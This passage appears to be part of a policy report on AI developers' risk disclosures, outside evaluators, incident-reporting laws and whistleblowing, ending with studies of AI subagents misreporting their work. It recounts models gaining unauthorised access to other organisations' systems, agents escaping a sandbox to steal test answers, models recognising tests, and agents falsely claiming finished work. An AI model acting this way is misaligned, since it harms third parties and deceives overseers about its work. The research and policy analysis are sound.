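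Delay has a similar effect. A developer that tests a model only after its own staff have used it for months has no results to disclose until then. A rule requiring testing before internal use would prevent this, if someone could find out when that use began. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, argues in a progress report to its supporters for periodic assessments of whole companies. Holding these assessments on fixed dates would also make it harder for a developer to time its tests around a release.

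A developer that discloses many embarrassing facts may still have withheld something worse. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several such disclosures from Anthropic's August report, including a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources and a training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. Mowshowitz views the August report favourably, provided Anthropic has not silently left out the worst.

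### How far the result depends on the tester's effort

A developer that runs a weak test isn't necessarily being dishonest, since strong tests are expensive. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. A tester who tries ten times has an 18% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, and one who tries 100 times has an 87% chance. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 failures in a row. A criminal who needs only one success may be willing to try more than 299 times.

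An AI system's capabilities also depend on the software around the model. At a conference in October 2026, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that better supporting software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that an evaluator who tests only the model may therefore miss what a complete agent can do. But testing complete agents is expensive, and the methods are still developing.

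METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June, using a small set of tests meant to give a quick upper limit on what the model could do. The model attempted 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. The tests failed to establish an upper limit. METR concluded, partly from trends in earlier models and a little information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. It said a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information from the developer.

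Anthropic has the same difficulty with its own tests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had *saturated*, meaning that its models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure their full abilities. Even if a developer runs such a test honestly and publishes the score, the regulator will still not know how capable the model is.

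Test scores can also be too high. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that 64 of the tasks in a collection METR uses, about 34%, have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. It is unclear how many of those are among the 97 tasks METR uses to measure how long a task AI agents can complete. One of METR's researchers warned in a January post that many people overstate the precision of these measurements. METR (2026) found that the length of task agents could complete grew about sixfold in the nine months after it introduced the measurements. Small measurement errors can't easily explain growth that large, but a regulator that sets a threshold at an exact length needs more precision than a researcher looking for a trend.

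A model may influence its own test results. In a March review of an Anthropic report on sabotage, METR (2026) questioned the company's assessment of its model, partly because models may recognise that they are being tested.

Effort also affects what a company finds in its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases where the company's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. In August, while putting together transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, used a model to examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious. Anthropic found the fourth case before METR had reviewed anything,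 because preparing transcripts for an outside reader made it look again at its own records.

### METR's review of October 2026

On October 20, METR published its assessment of the misalignment section in Anthropic's August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight. They relied only on the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

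Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The reviewers' best guess was that this was correct, but they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to keep its models aligned. Of Anthropic's eight claims, the one about covert abilities seems to matter more to their agreement than those about undetected misalignment or safeguards.

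That makes the conclusion less likely to hold for later models. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe may have a successor strong enough to cause one, and good safeguards would matter more then. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger, and that models might be better at acting covertly than it believes.

Jurkovic and colleagues described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This is a serious weakness even if the report's conclusion is right. Suppose assessors rate as low-risk 95% of models whose risk is low, but also 80% of models whose risk is high. A reader who thought there was a 10% chance that a model's risk was high should still put it at 8.6% after seeing a low-risk rating.

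After seeing the examples missing from the public version, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had legitimate reasons to withhold these examples. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

But legitimate secrets also let developers hide bad results, just as missing tests do. Suppose all developers have tested their models, and half withhold their results for commercial reasons, whatever the results are. If the other half withhold only grades of 90, the regulator will again expect a danger of 60 when a developer reports nothing. Readers of the public report could know that Anthropic had withheld something, but not whether it would have worried them more.

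Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing. In response to the company's feedback, the reviewers made only minor wording changes and improved part of their method, and they did not change any of their conclusions.

A veto over publication can still distort what the public sees, even if the developer never asks for a change to a review. Suppose each of three independent reviewers has a 30% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model. A developer that hired all three would have a 66% chance of getting at least one favourable review, and could publish only that one. Readers could allow for this if they knew how many reviews the developer had ordered.

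### Who chooses the reviewers and controls what they publish

Anthropic's first report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), concluded that the risk from the company's models was very low but not fully negligible. METR (2025) agreed, after receiving the full report and a draft of an internal review and interviewing key employees. It thought the redactions in the public version were justified on balance.

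In May 2026 METR published a much more critical review of a different section, on the risk that a model could automate research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as negative. The survey was also too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed because its own tests suggested the model was not capable enough, and because no one had publicly reported that the model had automated research in an important field. A reviewer without its own evidence could only have said that Anthropic had not proved its case.

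Since October 2026, six METR employees have worked inside Anthropic with company equipment and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories and decides which material falls into them.

The first results came in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

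On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders will struggle to settle a dispute over a threshold when they cannot see the best evidence on either side.

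METR did have the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was missing. This restores part of Grossman and Milgrom's argument, because readers no longer have to guess whether evidence was withheld, and they have the judgement of someone who has seen it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, similarly assures readers that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

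OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of Apollo's agreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

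| Assessment | What the reviewers could see | What the developer could withhold | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Any part of the review, or all of it | Risk probably low, but the evidence is far from adequate |
| METR on automated research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Extensive internal data | Any non-public information | Risk low, but the models may have crossed a warning threshold |
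| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Not yet published |

Mowshowitz welcomes the OpenAI agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, promised in September. METR, for example, will choose its own priorities when it looks for misaligned behaviour, but only within a single large training run. Another assessor, Goodfire, seems to Mowshowitz to be doing contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

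In all these arrangements, the developer decides who gets access. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it. METR is a nonprofit funded by donors, so it has less to lose than a firm that relies on fees from developers. But it can't do its work without access, which a developer can withdraw. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support such evaluators, including how to fund them.

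The writer SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to the industry, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners working inside the banks they oversee, but those examiners have state authority.

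In its published work, METR has twice called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and has corrected the company's survey count, which suggests that it is not a captive reviewer. Yet each of these reviews also accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was low or very low. An independent reviewer would accept that conclusion if the risk really was low, but a reviewer anxious to keep its access might accept it too. The most important reviews will be those in which a developer wants to release a model and the reviewer thinks the risk is high.

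### When developers overstate capability or danger

A developer that wants to impress investors and customers may overstate what its models can do. In December 2023 Google published a video that appeared to show its Gemini model responding to speech and moving images in real time, but Google had prompted the model with still images and text. The company said the prompts and answers were real, though shortened, and that the video was meant to inspire developers.

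In April 2025 Meta advertised a high score for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The score came from an experimental version adapted for conversation, different from the one Meta released. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement. The released version ranked far lower once it was added to the site. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained its models on test answers.

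Both exaggerations came to light because outsiders could compare the claim with a product. Claims about work inside a company are harder to check. Anthropic has said that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development work, an estimate that relies on ratings from its own models. Investors and regulators both see the figure, so it is not obvious whether Anthropic would gain by overstating or understating it. METR's November assessment covered the same subject, but Anthropic's redactions leave outsiders little to compare the figure with.

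Some critics also accuse developers of exaggerating danger. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, saying it feared misuse. Critics called this a publicity stunt, but OpenAI described it as an experiment in responsible disclosure. When OpenAI released the full model that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The lack of such evidence does not show that the original warning was insincere, since a precaution can be reasonable even if the harm never comes.

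Costly decisions, such as Anthropic's pause in releases, can make a company's warnings more credible. In October 2026 Amodei pointed to several others in reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had criticised Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that they included delaying a model, strictly filtering requests related to biology, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of these decisions. A costly decision is weaker evidence of sincerity if the company would have had to make it anyway.

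Among other things, Calvin criticised a letter in which Anthropic reassured Congress about the incidents where its models gained access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence that the models had misaligned goals. It later walked this back, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

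## What the law requires developers to report, and why incidents go unreported

Outside reviewers can examine the evidence a developer gives them, but they cannot examine an incident that nobody has disclosed. California and the European Union now require developers to report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. Whether a company complies depends partly on how much it expects to lose by reporting compared with staying silent.

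### When reporting pays

A company that cares only about its own costs will report an incident if

cost of reporting < chance of discovery × cost of being caught hiding it

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that a government can learn about violations it would otherwise miss if it sets the fine for self-reported violations slightly below what violators would expect to pay by staying silent.

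Suppose 20 of 100 developers break a safety rule each year. The regulator inspects ten developers at random and fines any violator it finds $10 million. Each violator has a 10% chance of being inspected, so it expects to pay $1 million, and the regulator catches two a year on average. If the regulator reduces the fine to $900,000 for developers that report themselves, all 20 do so. It then needs to inspect only eight of the other 80 to keep the chance of inspection at 10%. It learns of ten times as many violations with fewer inspections, and developers have almost as much reason as before to avoid a violation.

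This assumes that the fine is the only harm a company risks by reporting. Kolt and colleagues point out that a report may also reveal commercially sensitive details to rivals, damage the company's reputation and expose it to lawsuits. Competitors that don't report avoid all of this. Customers may still leave even if the regulator reduces the fine.

Suppose that preparing a report costs a developer $500,000, and that it loses another $20 million in sales and lawsuits if the public learns of the incident. If the regulator publishes every report, a developer that reports an incident loses $20.5 million. If the regulator keeps reports confidential, the incident may still leak, but suppose a leak is equally likely whether or not the developer reports it. Then the $20 million doesn't affect whether the developer reports.

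| Chance of discovery | Penalty needed if reports are public | Penalty needed if reports are confidential |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $185 million | $5 million |
| 25% | $62 million | $2 million |
| 50% | $21 million | $1 million |
| 90% | $2.8 million | $0.6 million |

Confidentiality makes reporting much more attractive to companies, although the public then hears less about incidents. A company caught in a cover-up would probably lose more trust than one whose incident merely leaked, and that loss has the same effect as a larger penalty. Some companies will report just because the law requires it.

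### The rules in December 2026

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires them to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters it learns in training), and this leads to death or injury;
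- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

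The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026. The EU's AI Act (2024) defines a serious incident more broadly and covers smaller models, since it presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Developers of such models can use a voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, to show that they comply.

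| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| What counts as an incident | The four kinds listed above | The same four kinds | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights. The code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches |
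| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Officials must protect confidential information |
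| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Risk assessments | Published summaries for new models, and summaries of internal risks for the state, normally every three months | The same | Under the code, a safety report to the AI Office for each model with systemic risk |

Both states also require developers to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

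The American penalties are small for the companies they cover. They apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so California's maximum is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents, but the California law sets no fine if they don't. In the earlier example with confidential reports, a $1 million penalty is enough to deter a developer from hiding an incident only if the chance of discovery is above 50%. The EU could fine a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion up to $600 million.

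The deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that investigates slowly may have longer to report. New York's 72 hours can begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, even if it is still investigating.

The two states ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with the same maximum penalties as for a missing report, but they exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A prosecutor would find it hard to prove that a low risk estimate was dishonest, since a single accident can happen even if the estimate was right. Internal messages or a witness would be better evidence of dishonesty.

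The states also give developers some choice in what they assess. A large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that, without a minimum standard, such a duty can lead companies to skip or weaken their assessments. California and New York reduce this problem by requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers internal risks, but each company writes its own framework.

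Both states require developers who remove information from the documents they publish to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and to keep the original for five years. The public will learn about incident reports mainly through anonymised annual summaries, which California will begin publishing in 2027 and New York in 2028. Because there are so few large developers, officials may have to leave out a lot of detail to avoid identifying the company involved.

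Federal law could still replace the state rules. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some of them. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws. As of November 29, 2026, none of the main federal attempts to do so was a statute.

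Congress can override state laws, and the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would do so. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would receive incident reports, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the sponsor's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, among the laws the bill would displace. But in November Trahan, one of the sponsors, called for letting stricter state laws stand. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

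### A break-in that the definition may not cover

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said the attack had come from agents running on two of its models, one unreleased, during an internal test of hacking skills. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safety filters for the test and confined the agents to a computing environment without internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to get the test's answers, apparently without any human telling them to.

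Arnold and Llerena examined whether the state laws required OpenAI to report this. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as death or injury, and nobody was hurt. That leaves deception by the model, which has three conditions:

| Condition | Reason to think the incident met it | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The agents bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers | They may simply have used every means available, and public accounts do not show whether they tried to hide it |
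| This happened outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour | The test was meant to take place in a closed environment, not to include an attack on a real company | It was a test of offensive hacking |
| It showed a materially increased catastrophic risk | The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without human oversight | There were no injuries and the financial loss was limited, far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |

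The incident has to meet all three conditions. Arnold and Llerena consider the last the hardest to meet and conclude that OpenAI was arguably not required to report. One could argue that it was, since a model that attacks a company without being told to might cause far more damage in another setting. But a developer that prefers not to report can choose the narrower reading.

This uncertainty also weakens the penalty. Suppose a developer's lawyers think an incident has a 60% chance of meeting each of the three conditions, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all three is then only 22%, so even if everyone knows about the incident, the developer expects to pay at most about $220,000 under California law for not reporting it.

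The definition is also circular. Governments need incident reports partly to learn whether a model was deceptive and what its behaviour implies about future risk, but somebody has to investigate both questions before anyone can say whether the law requires a report.

The EU code fits the case better because it lists cyberattacks among the serious cybersecurity breaches that a developer should report within five days. It is less clear how far the code covers an internal test of an unreleased model, since the AI Act's duties mainly concern models that companies put on the EU market.

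Even if SB 53 required OpenAI to report the break-in, the report could be very short. It would need to include only the date, a brief description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list details that such a report might omit, including how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice the breach and whether there had been earlier warning signs.

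They recommend requiring developers to report the theft of a model or a loss of control, even if no harm results, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or weak security. If writing a report quickly would get in the way of containing an incident, a developer could send a brief notice first and a fuller report later. Less urgent cases could have longer deadlines. Regulators would need the power to investigate and to update the rules. New York's office can already consider asking for more information after an incident, but it may not be able to widen the definition of "incident", which is part of the statute.

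Experience in other industries suggests that companies will exploit narrow definitions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews incident reporting in nine American industries. It cites a study of state laws that required companies to report data breaches unless the stolen data was encrypted. Some companies did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. Carmakers similarly took advantage of unclear rules on reporting safety defects, and one denied a problem for which it later recalled its cars.

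A broad definition that includes near misses can produce too many reports. Wei and Heim's review cites an estimate that near misses in healthcare are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If AI were similar, ten harmful incidents could come with 3,000 near misses, and a small government office might struggle to find the important reports.

### Confidential reporting in aviation and rail

In American aviation, pilots, air traffic controllers and others report many near misses through a separate voluntary system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, the US space agency, has run it since the 1970s. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, removes names from the reports, and the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), generally cannot use them to punish anyone. By 2023 the system had received more than two million reports, and it has revealed hazards that other sources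 missed.

The immunity protects a pilot from a fine or suspension only if the violation was accidental, the pilot reports it within ten days, and the pilot has no recent record of violations. The FAA can still record that the violation took place, and the immunity does not cover crimes or accidents.

The railway industry tried to copy this system, with NASA again receiving the reports, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part. Some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim think AI developers might be similarly reluctant. They compete fiercely and have been unwilling to share technical details that investigators would need. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions. Close cooperation like that between the FAA and airlines could also give AI companies too much influence over their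 regulator.

The direct evidence that immunity increases reporting is fairly weak. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports, but the survey did not measure whether they actually reported more. The aviation system receives many reports, but immunity may not be the reason, because the system also offers confidentiality, a recipient that pilots trust and regular feedback about hazards.

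Legal duties can produce many reports. Manufacturers legally required to report problems with medical devices submit about 90% of the reports in a central database of the US Food and Drug Administration, according to one analysis. Another study found that when states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, complaints about identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%. Companies may have protected data better because they knew they would have to report breaches.

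Immunity can also reduce the incentive to prevent incidents. In the earlier example, a developer that reported its own violation paid $900,000. Suppose it could spend $300,000 on precautions that would cut its chance of a violation from 50% to 10%. They would save it $360,000 in expected fines, so they would be worth buying. If reporting a violation brought full immunity, the precautions would save nothing in fines, and the developer might not buy them.

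This matters less for pilots, who have a strong reason to avoid crashes even without fines. An AI developer may bear only a small part of the harm its models cause. Immunity would therefore be safer for near misses than for incidents that hurt people. It could also cover only the report itself, so that courts could not use the report as evidence but victims could still sue with other proof.

Wei and Heim note that a single reporting system rarely works well both for learning from incidents and for holding companies responsible for them, and that a government may need a separate system for each purpose. For AI, it could require reports of serious harm and have an agency with no power to punish collect reports of near misses. California partly separates these roles under SB 53, with the Office of Emergency Services receiving incident reports and the attorney general enforcing the act. But either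 office can pass the reports to other state agencies or the federal government, and the act does not give companies immunity for what they report. An incident is not itself a violation, but a report could reveal that a developer had broken its own safety framework, for which it can be fined.

Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting developers from some of the legal liability that reporting creates, while penalizing negligent or deliberate misreporting. In a voluntary scheme, developers could also pay money in advance and get it back gradually as long as they took part in good faith. They would lose money if they stopped cooperating, as with the deposits discussed earlier. But someone would have to judge whether a developer that reported nothing had anything to report.

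### What employees can reveal

Even if a company hides an incident, some of its employees will know about it. Suppose 50 people know, and each independently has a 2% chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one of them tells is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. If fear of dismissal halves each person's chance to 1%, that figure falls to 39%. In the earlier example with confidential reports, the penalty needed to make the company report would then rise from about $0.8 million to $1.3 million, which is above California's maximum.

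SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously within the company and give them monthly updates on the investigation.

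If an employee sues and shows that a protected disclosure probably contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. The special protections in SB 53 cover only a small part of a company's staff, though California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations.

New York's final law has no whistleblower protections of its own, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). In Congress, an earlier draft from the FRONTIER Act's sponsors included such protections, as Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026) describe in *US Federal*, but *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act itself omits them. The bill would let any member of the public, including an employee of the company concerned,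 report an incident to the government, but it would not protect that employee's job.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

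The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

These accounts do not show whether OpenAI's reasons were justified. Both could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule in raising a legitimate concern. The case does show a possible gap in SB 53, which does not list outside evaluators such as METR among the people to whom employees can safely disclose a danger. Concerns the researchers raised with their managers could be protected, but only if they were about a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act.

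Evaluators who work inside AI companies depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Even if OpenAI had good reason to dismiss the three researchers, staff who do not know exactly what the researchers did wrong may avoid conversations that the company would have allowed.

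## When AI subagents report to an orchestrator

An engineer who runs AI subagents can usually look at a log of everything they did, unlike an evaluator who has to rely on a company's staff. But reading every log in full would use up much of the time an orchestrator saves by delegating, so orchestrators often act on the subagents' reports alone.

### What subagents report and why they may shade it

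| Report | What the orchestrator decides | Likely distortion | What would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is finished | Whether to accept the work | Claiming success after a failure | The log, or a test of the result |
| Confidence in the result | Whether to check it | Too high | The success rate over many similar tasks |
| Problems met on the way | Whether to warn the user or change the plan | Leaving them out | The log, if someone knows what to look for |
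| Time or computing power needed | How much to grant | Too high | The same task with a smaller budget |

A manufacturer inflates its forecast for profit, and the closest equivalent for a subagent is the reward it received in training. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader cannot tell finished work from a convincing claim that it is finished, it rewards both equally.

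Smyth and colleagues point out that this matters most on hard tasks, because finishing the task takes more work while claiming to have finished it still takes little effort. They suggest two ways the habit could arise. The grader may have rewarded false claims directly, or the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did the work it reported, so nothing in training distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. They did not test either explanation, but OpenAI has attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

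OpenAI says it reduced such claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The effect does not seem to extend to every kind of task. When Smyth and colleagues tested three later OpenAI models, the GPT-5.6 series, on long file reviews, 93.6% of the incomplete reviews were misleading.

Ordinary tests of AI agents do little to discourage false claims of success. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) notes that a benchmark usually gives a failed run the same score whether the agent admits the failure or claims success.

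### What a false report costs

Suppose an orchestrator has handed out ten subtasks. Five have a 95% chance of success and five have a 60% chance, and only the subagents know which are which. Checking a result takes 1 point off the orchestrator's score, and accepting a failed result takes off 10. Checks catch every failure, and repairs take off no points.

A check is worth running if the chance of failure is above 10%. With honest reports, the orchestrator checks only the five unreliable subtasks. If it ignores the reports, it has to assume that each subtask has the average failure rate of 22.5%, so it checks all ten.

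| What happens | Cost of the five reliable subtasks | Cost of the five unreliable subtasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports are honest | 5 × 0.05 × 10 = 2.5 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 7.5 |
| The orchestrator ignores reports and checks everything | 5 × 1 = 5 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 10 |
| All subagents claim 95% and the orchestrator believes them | 2.5 | 5 × 0.4 × 10 = 20 | 22.5 |

Compared with checking everything, relying on honest reports reduces the loss by 2.5, while believing false ones increases it by 12.5. An orchestrator that must either trust all the reports or ignore them all should trust them only if the chance of this kind of exaggeration is below one in six. Smaller exaggerations may do no harm. If a subagent claims 85% when the truth is 60%, the orchestrator still checks its work because the claim is below 90%.

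### How often agents claim success falsely

Agents in the file reviews had a long task that they could have completed, but they often hid that they had not finished it. Agents that falsely claimed to have completed the review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

Smyth and colleagues also ran 1,200 reviews, either requiring or prohibiting subagents. Agents with subagents were more likely to open every file. But when a review was still incomplete, the final response hid the gap in 83 to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The experiment does not show whether the subagents left the gap out of their reports or the orchestrator left it out of its own. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying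 them".

These rates come from demanding reviews that researchers designed to bring out the behaviour, so they do not apply to all work. Developers now look for the problem themselves. Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models report scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

AI customer service agents seem less likely to claim false success when someone else can check the result. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated conversations between customers and agents running on eight families of models. In airline and retail tasks, the agent claimed success in 45 to 48% of the cases where it had failed, for example by announcing a refund that wasn't in the database. In telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the outcome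 themselves, the figure was 3%. The telecoms tasks also differed in other ways, so Advani calls for tests in more settings before attributing the whole difference to the customer's check.

A model's honesty can also change when a false claim earns it nothing. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small language model on arithmetic puzzles that required combining four numbers to reach a target. A program checked each answer, and admitting a failure did not affect the reward. They repeated the training 20 times from a model that had already learned to admit failures.

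The 20 resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. In a further test, the researchers changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects rounding. The share of failures admitted then ranged from 19% to 85%.

On average, the 20 models admitted 63% of their failures, compared with 68% before this training. The reward did nothing to maintain admissions of failure, though it did not consistently push the models towards concealment either. Their use of the harmless phrase "Thanks for the question" drifted in the same way until Feng and colleagues gave them an explicit rule for when to use it. So even if a retrained model does the task as well as the previous one, an engineer cannot assume it is as honest.

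Asking the model about its own habits is unlikely to settle the matter. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared how models said they would behave with what they did. When the models were asked directly about a situation, the correlation was only 0.04, and they understated their harmful behaviour. Most of the understatement disappeared when they were asked about models in general.

### Language models in supply-chain and cheap-talk games

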